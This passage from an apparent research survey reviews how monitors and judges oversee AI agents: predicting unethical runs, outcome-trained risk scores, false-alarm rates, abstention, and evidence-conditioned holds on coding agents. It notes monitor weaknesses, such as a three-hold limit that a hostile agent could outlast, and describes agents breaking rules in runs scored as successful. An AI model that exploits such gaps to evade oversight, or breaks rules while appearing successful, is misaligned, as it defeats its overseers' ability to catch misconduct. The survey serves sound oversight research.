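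The gap doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion, because stepwise checking also hid the other later steps, required a separate decision on each step, and let one objection decide the result. The monitor's instructions were to judge only the current step and assume the earlier ones had already been checked. A monitor that accepted step 3 therefore had no way to flag it at step 8, when a contradiction appeared. A cleaner test would remove only the conclusion and have the monitor give one verdict on the rest.

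The gap is also small compared with the differences among the monitors. In stepwise checking, Fable 5 raised false alarms on 3% of sound solutions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 82%. With complete solutions, they did so on 4% and 92%, so stepwise checking did not cause the difference between them.

Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly how a conclusion can influence a monitor. Seven of the models read complete solutions that ended in a wrong answer, along with a reference answer that the researchers described as known to be correct. This reference was either the correct answer or the same wrong answer that the solution gave. The monitors flagged the solutions 66 percentage points less often when the reference matched the wrong answer, although the reasoning was identical. A monitor that has to act before the solution reaches a conclusion can't compare that conclusion with a reference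 answer.

### Evidence still to come

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict misconduct. It contains 1,000 short runs in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, on the same task. The tasks come from academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In one example, an agent managing PhD admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses applicants' fit with the faculty. Each step is normal, but together they could be preparation for favouring chosen candidates. The benchmark cuts each unethical run before the first openly unethical step.

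After reading every step before the cut, people scored 0.907 at identifying unethical runs, GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, and three versions of Qwen3Guard scored between 0.175 and 0.261. These are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 was the most advanced model the researchers could use under European data-protection rules, so newer models may do better.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of

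2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

GPT-4o scored 0.613, which is worse than flagging everything.

Prediction is possible here because the prefixes of ethical and unethical runs differ. GPT-5-mini wrote the unethical runs to fit a hidden objective, and a second model rated their steps as fitting that objective about twice as well as the steps of the ethical runs. The total variation distance between the two kinds of prefix is therefore well above zero. Some errors come from poor use of the available clues. For example, one Qwen3 model's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588 when it reasoned before answering. An automated review of the Qwen models' reasoning attributed their misses mainly to trusting formal procedures and judging each step in isolation.

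But a clue does not prove a violation, since the admissions agent could revise the weights and then treat every applicant fairly. Even the human annotators agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The human F1 score also leaves out annotators who scored below 0.3. A model wrote the runs, which have only 5 to 10 steps, so real misconduct may leave different clues.

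*PreAct-Bench* also calculates how the monitors would perform if only 8% of runs were unethical. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but would miss 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma3-27B would miss only 14%, but just 35% of its alarms would be correct. No model would meet the paper's fairly lenient standard, under which a monitor may miss at most 25% of unethical runs and at least 70% of its alarms must be correct. The 8% is an estimate of how many user requests are malicious, and agents may misbehave much less often. If the rate were 1%, the same error rates would make only about 6% of Gemma3-27B's alarms correct.

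In unplanned failures, clues may also come late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to read failed conversations and agent runs to the end, then rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Across five datasets, the models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant. The first such turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 runs showed a similar pattern. These ratings rely on hindsight, so they don't show what a monitor could have inferred at the time, but they suggest that much of a run may contain little evidence of the failure.

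### Learning from how runs end

Labelling every step of a run is expensive, while companies often record final outcomes anyway. This makes it attractive to train a monitor on outcomes alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, did this with about 62,000 runs from four agent benchmarks. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Software turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, the result and its status.
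2. A small neural network sorts the record into one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training.
3. A second network keeps a running summary of the events and updates a risk score after every step.

A language model helps to design the record format, but none runs during monitoring.

The training labels depend on a warning horizon. With a horizon of three steps, a prefix counts as positive if the run fails and ends within three more steps. If a 20-step run makes a fatal mistake at step 5, its prefixes are therefore labeled negative until step 17. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive, including those that end before any mistake.

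With an unlimited horizon, the same prefix can receive opposite labels. In one example, two agents try to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. Both diagnose the problem and top up the customer's data. One then corrects the network mode and succeeds, while the other repeats repairs without changing the mode and fails. Their shared opening is therefore labeled positive in one run and negative in the other.

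The conflict is harmless if the monitor's score is a probability. Suppose a fraction p of the runs with this opening fail, and the monitor gives the opening a score of r. Training tries to minimise the average loss,

−p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r).

Its derivative, (1 − p)/(1 − r) − p/r, is zero only when r = p, so the best score is 0.3 if 30 of 100 such runs fail. Huang and colleagues also build a simplified diagram of how runs develop, where they again keep conflicting labels as counts instead of discarding them.

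The labels mislead only if someone reads them as verdicts on the opening. More data would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but would not move it to 0 or 1, because the runs differ only after the opening. The right score also depends on the agent, since a better agent might fail only 5% of the time after the same opening. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well their monitor works with unfamiliar agents or tasks.

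On familiar tasks, a monitor trained on outcomes did much better than a language model that was simply asked. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which a random ranking scores about the same as the share of positive prefixes. With a three-step horizon, the trained monitor scored between 0.556 and 0.836 on the four benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no training examples, scored between 0.080 and 0.450 on samples of 200 prefixes. Its lowest score was no better than chance, since 8.7% of the prefixes in that benchmark were positive. The test probably favours the trained monitor, which had learned from other runs of the same tasks and so had some information about how long they usually last.

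Baidya and colleagues try to make better use of evidence that is rare and late. They begin with a simple predictor, trained by giving every prefix the final outcome as its label. A second network reads complete runs and gives each turn k a risk sₖ and a weight πₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. Its prediction for the run is

Σ πₖ sₖ.

Only this total has to match the outcome, so the network can learn to put most of the weight on a few turns. The exact weights depend on the whole run, so another network learns to estimate them from the prefix. The final risk score combines the largest contributions so far with the simple predictor's score.

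A separate policy then decides after each turn whether to raise an alert or wait. It aims to maximise

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay,

where the operator chooses α. Suppose an alert now would be right 70% of the time, and waiting for another 30% of the run would raise this to 80%. If delay is the share of the run that has passed, waiting gains 0.1α and costs 0.3(1 − α), so it is worthwhile only if α is above 0.75. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alerts can choose a high α, and one who needs time to intervene can choose a lower one. The same trained policy handles both.

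Monitors can be more accurate when they wait longer. On customer-support conversations, a monitor that used only the turn-level evidence was 89% accurate, compared with 81% for the combined score under the same simple alert rule. But its alerts came so late that it offered a worse overall trade-off between accuracy and delay. Ignoring delay, the best accuracy Baidya and colleagues reached with the learned policy ranged from 78% for conversations about donating to charity to 94% for simulated household tasks. In the donation conversations, the monitor had to predict whether a person would agree to give, and that person may not have decided yet.

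They also asked leading language models for a probability of failure after every turn. This gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and earliness than the trained monitor on all five datasets, although the best of these models was more accurate on the household tasks, at 97%. Each decision by GPT-5.2 also cost more than 1,000 times as much as one by the trained monitor.

### Many chances for a false alarm

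A live monitor may check a run after every step, which gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm at 2% of its checks and an acceptable run has 50 of them. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

About 64% of acceptable runs would therefore trigger an alarm. To bring this down to 5%, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

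Benchmarks that ask for one verdict per prefix can hide how false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same run repeatedly. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Sonnet flagged 6.5% of safe prefixes. If it checked safe runs at each of 24 steps and made independent errors at that rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 80% of them.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because the transcript at step 31 is almost the same as at step 30. A monitor that misreads an early message may misread it at every later check. Suppose 4% of acceptable runs trigger an alarm at half of their checks and the rest never do. The false-alarm rate per check is still 2%, but only 4% of runs have a false alarm. With 50 checks per run, a 2% rate per check could mean that anywhere from 2% of runs have a false alarm, if all the alarms fall in the same runs, to 100%, if every run has exactly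 one.

Dependence also affects remedies, such as a company acting only after two alarms in a row. With independent checks, this rule lowers the share of acceptable runs affected from 64% to about 2%. In the example with suspicious-looking runs, the share stays at almost exactly 4%, because those runs nearly always produce two alarms in a row at some point. Repeated checks are also less useful for catching violations when errors are dependent, since a monitor that missed a line once will probably miss it again.

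Huang and colleagues count runs instead of checks, so they don't have to model this dependence. They take the highest risk score from each successful run in a calibration set, then set the alert threshold so that about 10% of these maximums lie above it. One benchmark had 718 successful calibration runs, and the threshold was just above the 648th lowest maximum. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 719 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it crosses the threshold is therefore at most 71/719, or 9.9%, however the run's scores depend on one another.

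This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can exceed it. On that benchmark, the measured false-alarm rate ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on the warning horizon. The limit also fails if the agent or its tasks change after calibration. Sequential tests, which are used in statistical audits, are another way to control errors over repeated checks.

### What an alert can justify

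Some of the prefixes in these studies would allow a final verdict. Once an agent has emailed private notes to the wrong person, nothing it does later can undo the disclosure. But the tested monitors aren't reliable enough to give one. In the balanced prefix test by Wang and colleagues, 14% of Sonnet's alarms and 39% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. A company that treated these verdicts as final would clear many runs that already contained a violation.

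The prefixes in *PreAct-Bench* end before any violation has happened, so even a perfect reader shouldn't report one. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, which is a good reason to pay attention when it flags a run, and perhaps to put the run on hold, but doesn't prove that the flagged agent would have gone through with the misconduct. A judge that could abstain could give a better answer than "ethical" or "unethical".

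Monitors trained on outcomes also give only warnings. Huang and colleagues tested their monitor with an unlimited horizon on the benchmark that had 718 successful calibration runs. They report that it warned of 88% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful runs. Given the mix of runs in the test, about one in five alerts was for a run that went on to succeed, so stopping every flagged run would have prevented those successes.

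A different part of the same work comes closest to supporting final verdicts. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail customer-service runs against five explicit rules, such as a rule that an agent may cancel an order only while it is pending. They confirmed every apparent violation in the original transcript. In one run, an agent started a return, which changed the order's status, and then attempted an exchange that the new status didn't allow. The violation was certain at that step, regardless of what happened afterward.

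These checks also showed that a successful outcome can hide broken rules. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failures. In eight of the successful runs, the check could not determine whether the agent had followed one of the rules. A monitor trained only on outcomes would learn to treat the 21 successful runs that broke rules as good. Explicit rules are therefore a better basis for a verdict when the company can write them down and the transcript contains the relevant facts.

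A warning from a learned monitor can still be valuable if someone can act on it in time. Baidya and colleagues suggest handing the task to a person, making a new plan or ending a costly run. They didn't test whether any of these responses would have rescued the runs their monitor flagged.

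## Judges that can ask, abstain or hold an action

An overseer that receives a warning can often hold the action while looking for evidence, ask for a missing fact, or abstain, instead of letting the agent continue or stopping it for good. These options take time and attention, especially when false alarms are frequent, so the overseer needs to know when more evidence is worth having.

### The value of waiting

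Suppose an agent asks to make a payment, and 5% of such requests are fraudulent. Allowing a fraudulent payment costs 100, blocking a good one costs 8, and a correct decision costs nothing. By tomorrow, the overseer will know for certain whether this payment is good.

If the overseer decides today, the average loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from allowing the payment and 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 from blocking it. Choosing between them at random gives an average loss between those two, so deciding today means an average loss of at least 5. Waiting avoids both errors, so it is better if the loss from the delay is less than 5.

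In general, let p be the probability that the action is bad, L the loss from allowing a bad action and B the cost of blocking a good one. Perfect evidence is then worth

min(pL, (1 − p)B),

and waiting for it pays if the wait costs less than that. Allowing the action is cheaper as long as p is below B/(B + L), which is 8/108, or 7.4%, in the example. Evidence is most valuable at exactly that point, because the two choices then cost the same. If only 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, perfect evidence would be worth just 0.1, and holding every payment would probably cost more than it saved.

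The evidence that arrives is rarely perfect. The overseer will then choose the cheaper option for each possible finding s, so the evidence is worth

min(pL, (1 − p)B) − Σ min(P(bad, s) L, P(good, s) B).

The sum covers all possible findings, and P(bad, s) is the probability that the action is bad and the finding is s. Suppose a check flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 10% of good ones.

| Finding | Average cost of allowing | Average cost of blocking |
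|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.76 |
| No flag | 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.84 |

The overseer blocks flagged payments and allows the rest, at an average cost of 0.76 + 0.5 = 1.26. The check is therefore worth 5 − 1.26 = 3.74.

Evidence has value only if it can change the decision. At these costs, a check that flags 30% of fraudulent payments and 20% of good ones has no value. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 5% to 7.3%, which is still below the 7.4% threshold, so the overseer allows the payment either way.

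Waiting also doesn't help if the evidence will never arrive, as with some of the unknown verdicts on damaged logs. A hold at the wrong point can prevent the evidence from appearing. In the database case, freezing the agent at step 50 would keep the monitor from learning what the agent would do at step 51. It would be better to let the agent continue and hold the transfer when the agent requests it, because the request includes the destination.

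### Judges that choose a side anyway

The option to abstain helps only if the judge uses it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this with 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The judges received each claim with evidence collected by human annotators. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The dataset labels 150 of the claims as conflicting.

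One of these is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

The panel chose a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) to 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b), with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 near 30%. These rates are for instructions that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" answer by listing four situations that called for it, warning against reducing mixed evidence to one side and giving three worked examples. With instructions that only named and briefly explained the four answers, the four newer models chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The paper gives contradictory accounts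 of whether the stronger wording led to more or fewer false reports of conflict.

Xu tested whether the judges had simply overlooked the conflict by asking each one, in a new conversation without its earlier verdict, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra reported both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The test was not a reliable measure for the other two models, which often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting".

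Because the question itself draws attention to the conflict, the test shows that the two models could recognise it, but not that they had done so when they gave their verdicts.

Making the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 18% of claims with conflicting evidence, down from 29%, but it also wrongly reported a conflict on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still chose a side, its list included evidence against its verdict.

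Confidence and voting didn't solve the problem either. The panel's average confidence was 90% when it chose a side on a conflicting claim and 93% when it correctly chose a side on a one-sided claim, too small a difference to set a useful threshold. In 13 of 27 panel errors, one member had declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the panel's answer lowered the rate of these errors from 18.7% to 10%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

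The models also chose a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims that the dataset labels as having too little evidence. Further research could settle such a claim, but it may not help with a conflicting claim, because the judge already has evidence for both sides.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not confirm. In a trial with 20 claims, one reviewer thought the conflict should be left unresolved for three claims and another thought so for two, but they agreed on none of them. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be cases where choosing a side was reasonable.

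### Asking for one more fact

An abstention leaves open who should do what next. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested models on medical diagnosis and replaced abstention with two options, asking for one more fact about the patient or deferring to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts revealed, which gave 200 situations, and didn't tell the models how much was missing. A model that asked picked one question from a list, received the answer from the patient's file, and then had to diagnose or defer.

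The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked most often, including in half of the cases where it already had the whole file. Gemini asked in 6% of such cases and GPT in 2%.

Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen asked good questions by repeating 105 of its requests with a question drawn at random from the same list.

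| Result after the answer | Requested fact | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The differences in the first two rows are inconclusive. In 24 of the 105 cases, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. In the other 81, the requested fact led to a better result than the random one 16 times, a worse result 16 times and an equally good result 49 times, if a correct diagnosis ranks above deferring and deferring above a wrong diagnosis. Requested facts may have made Qwen more willing to decide without making its decisions more reliable. An overseer would gain little by delaying an action so that such a judge could request evidence.

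The extra options also did not improve on a plain choice between diagnosing and abstaining. Qwen gave 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses with that choice, compared with 78 correct and 30 wrong when it could ask or defer. It avoided 14 of its earlier errors and turned 15 abstentions into correct diagnoses, but it lost 43 diagnoses that had been right. Some of the loss may come from the 25 situations in which Qwen asked for facts when none were left, which ended the procedure without a decision.

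### Judges that gather their own evidence

Outside an experiment, nobody hands the judge a list of useful questions. In the earlier example of a slide deck emailed to a group, the judge would have to realise that the group's membership mattered and then look it up. You and colleagues describe judges that can do this as a repeated process:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T).

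Here sₜ is what the judge has established so far. The judge uses a policy π to choose a check aₜ, such as requesting the membership list from the mail system. The result oₜ, here a list with an external address on it, becomes part of the next state sₜ₊₁. After the last check, the judge derives its verdict ŷ from everything it has found. The number of checks T can be fixed in advance or depend on the findings. If it depends on the findings, then after every check the judge has to weigh the value of waiting.

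These checks can supply the state of files, databases or running programs that the transcript doesn't describe, or outside facts such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Asking several models for a score and counting their votes doesn't meet the survey's definition, because no check contributes a finding to the verdict.

You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured agreement with preferences, so they may be a poor measure of how well the judges find evidence. Tools also can't recover everything. When a judge reruns an agent's script, the script may behave differently than it did when the agent ran it.

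### Judging from a frozen summary

A company might want one model call to collect the evidence and another to give the verdict from that record alone. The record would be easy to store and review. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested this arrangement on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had stated a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each judged every pair in both orders under four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

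In structured judging, a single call listed criteria and evidence and then picked the better answer. In evidence locking, one call recorded the evidence without picking a winner, and a second call picked one from that record alone. Claude agreed with human preferences 76.0% of the time with structured judging and 71.7% with evidence locking, while GPT-5 agreed 75.6% and 70.0% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict more often with evidence locking, by 9.5 percentage points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5. Evidence locking also used more than twice as many tokens for Claude.

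Structured judging did about as well as judging without a list, so writing the evidence down did no harm in itself. Locking adds a second call, fixes the record and removes the original answers all at once, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss. Most plausibly, the record left out something important and the second call couldn't recover it.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate what such an omission costs. Suppose two equally common cases produce the same summary. Blocking the action saves 10 in one case and costs 6 in the other. An overseer who can tell them apart blocks only the first and gains 5 on average. With just the summary, the best choice is to block both, which gains 2, so the summary has cost 3. In general, if D is the saving from blocking instead of allowing and E stands for the average, the loss is

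½ (E|D| − E|E[D | summary]|).

It is zero if cases with the same summary always require the same decision. A summary's length therefore doesn't determine whether it includes the details needed to decide correctly.

Singh recommends keeping the record but also showing the final judge the original answers. The result doesn't count against locking an agent's log before a random audit, because the auditor reads the log itself. Another precaution is to delay summarising. In *CoEM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system for reading long documents that keeps possibly useful passages word for word until later text shows whether they matter. In the question sets they examined, 32% to 45% of sampled questions depended on evidence whose relevance became clear only later.

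### Holding a coding agent's edits

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews a long-running agent's whole trajectory and can pause the session for the user to examine. A hold can also depend on specific evidence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, apply this to agents that change code before they have looked at enough of it. Their system, ECLoop, controls which of the agent's actions take effect:

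1. A language model reads the task and the structure of the code and writes a list of conditions. For example, the agent may have to inspect every function that calls the one it wants to edit.
2. Ordinary software links each condition to particular functions and files, and drops any condition it can't check.
3. The agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely. The software tracks which conditions these steps have met and shows the agent which ones remain.
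4. When the agent tries to edit or submit code, the software checks the conditions for that action. If any is unmet, it holds the action and tells the agent what is missing.
5. After three holds on the same target, the software lets the action through and records the unmet conditions.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop with two models and two agent programs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are based on real software problems.

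| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens, because the holds prevented unproductive work that would have used more tokens than the holds did. When the model instead reviewed and revised its finished code, the success rate fell slightly. In a smaller test with 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 63 without the reminders of missing evidence, and 58 with the reminders but without the holds.

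Xu and colleagues attribute the tasks lost with mini-swe-agent to holds that ran out. The agent kept proposing a change without gathering the missing evidence, the software released the change after the third hold, and the resulting code was wrong. They don't report how many releases ended well, so it isn't clear whether a permanent block would have done better.

Letting the action through is a sensible default for code that still has to pass tests and review, but a poor one for a payment that nobody can recover. If the evidence hasn't arrived by the deadline, the overseer must decide without it and should allow the payment only if p is below B/(B + L). The agent's repeated failure to supply evidence may be a reason to raise p.

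A fixed number of holds also works better against careless agents than hostile ones, because an agent that knows the limit can try a fourth time. The conditions can confirm that the agent opened a file, but not that it understood what it read. In these experiments, the same model wrote the conditions and drove the agent, so it may have overlooked the same things in both roles.

### Restart, continue or abstain

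When a monitor predicts that a run will fail, the operator can stop it and start again from the beginning. This helps only if the new attempt has a good chance of success. Let q be the probability that the current run would succeed if it continued, and r the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor raises an alarm on a fraction t of the runs that would fail and a fraction f of those that would succeed. A restart turns a coming failure into a success with probability r, and a coming success into a failure with probability 1 − r. As Jain and Vedam show, restarting after every alarm therefore changes the success rate by

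(1 − q) t r − q f (1 − r).

Suppose that half of all runs would succeed, that t is 0.9 and that f is 0.1. The predictions are then right 90% of the time, but the monitor's usefulness depends on r.

| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | Change from restarting after alarms | Change from restarting every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 points | −50 points |
| 10% | 0 points | −40 points |
| 80% | +35 points | +30 points |

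When fresh attempts never succeed, the accurate monitor makes matters worse, and even a perfect one could save only money. When they succeed 80% of the time, the monitor looks very useful, but the operator could get 30 of the 35 points by restarting every run without it. Compared with the better of always continuing and always restarting, a perfect monitor adds

min((1 − q) r, q (1 − r)),

which has the same form as the value of perfect evidence about the payment. Here it is 10 points.

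In practice, the operator has to estimate q and r from past attempts at the same task. Jain and Vedam calculate a confidence interval for each and apply this rule:

- Restart if the whole interval for a fresh attempt lies above the interval for continuing.
- Continue if it lies entirely below.
- Abstain if the intervals overlap.

They widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, so that there is at least a 95% probability that all the definite answers are correct. This guarantee requires the attempts to be independent and made under unchanged conditions. If the rule abstains, the run may continue by default, but the abstention is not evidence that continuing is better.

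Choosing at random helps no more here than in the database case. Suppose the current run will either finish at its next step or never finish, and the operator can't tell which. A fresh attempt can succeed only if the current run will never finish, and then with probability r. Jain and Vedam prove that in one of these two cases, any policy's probability of success is at least r/(1 + r) lower than that of the best choice. When r is 50%, this gap is at least a third.

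Jain and Vedam applied the rule to 130 earlier runs by coding agents, with five attempts for each combination of task and model. At six possible restart points, this gave 103 comparisons with at least one run still in progress. The rule abstained on all of them.

Five attempts on each side were too few for the rule to reach a decision. Even if all five fresh attempts had succeeded and all five continued runs had failed, the intervals would have been about 15% to 100% and 0% to 85%, which overlap. With the correction that Jain and Vedam used, the rule needs at least 14 attempts on each side to reach a decision, even when the results are that one-sided.

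Conclusions based on simple averages would have been fragile. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting unfinished runs after 16 model calls appeared to raise the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from one failed run on one of seven tasks and did not recur on new tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same policy lowered the estimated success rate by 42 percentage points because many of that model's successful runs needed more than 16 calls.
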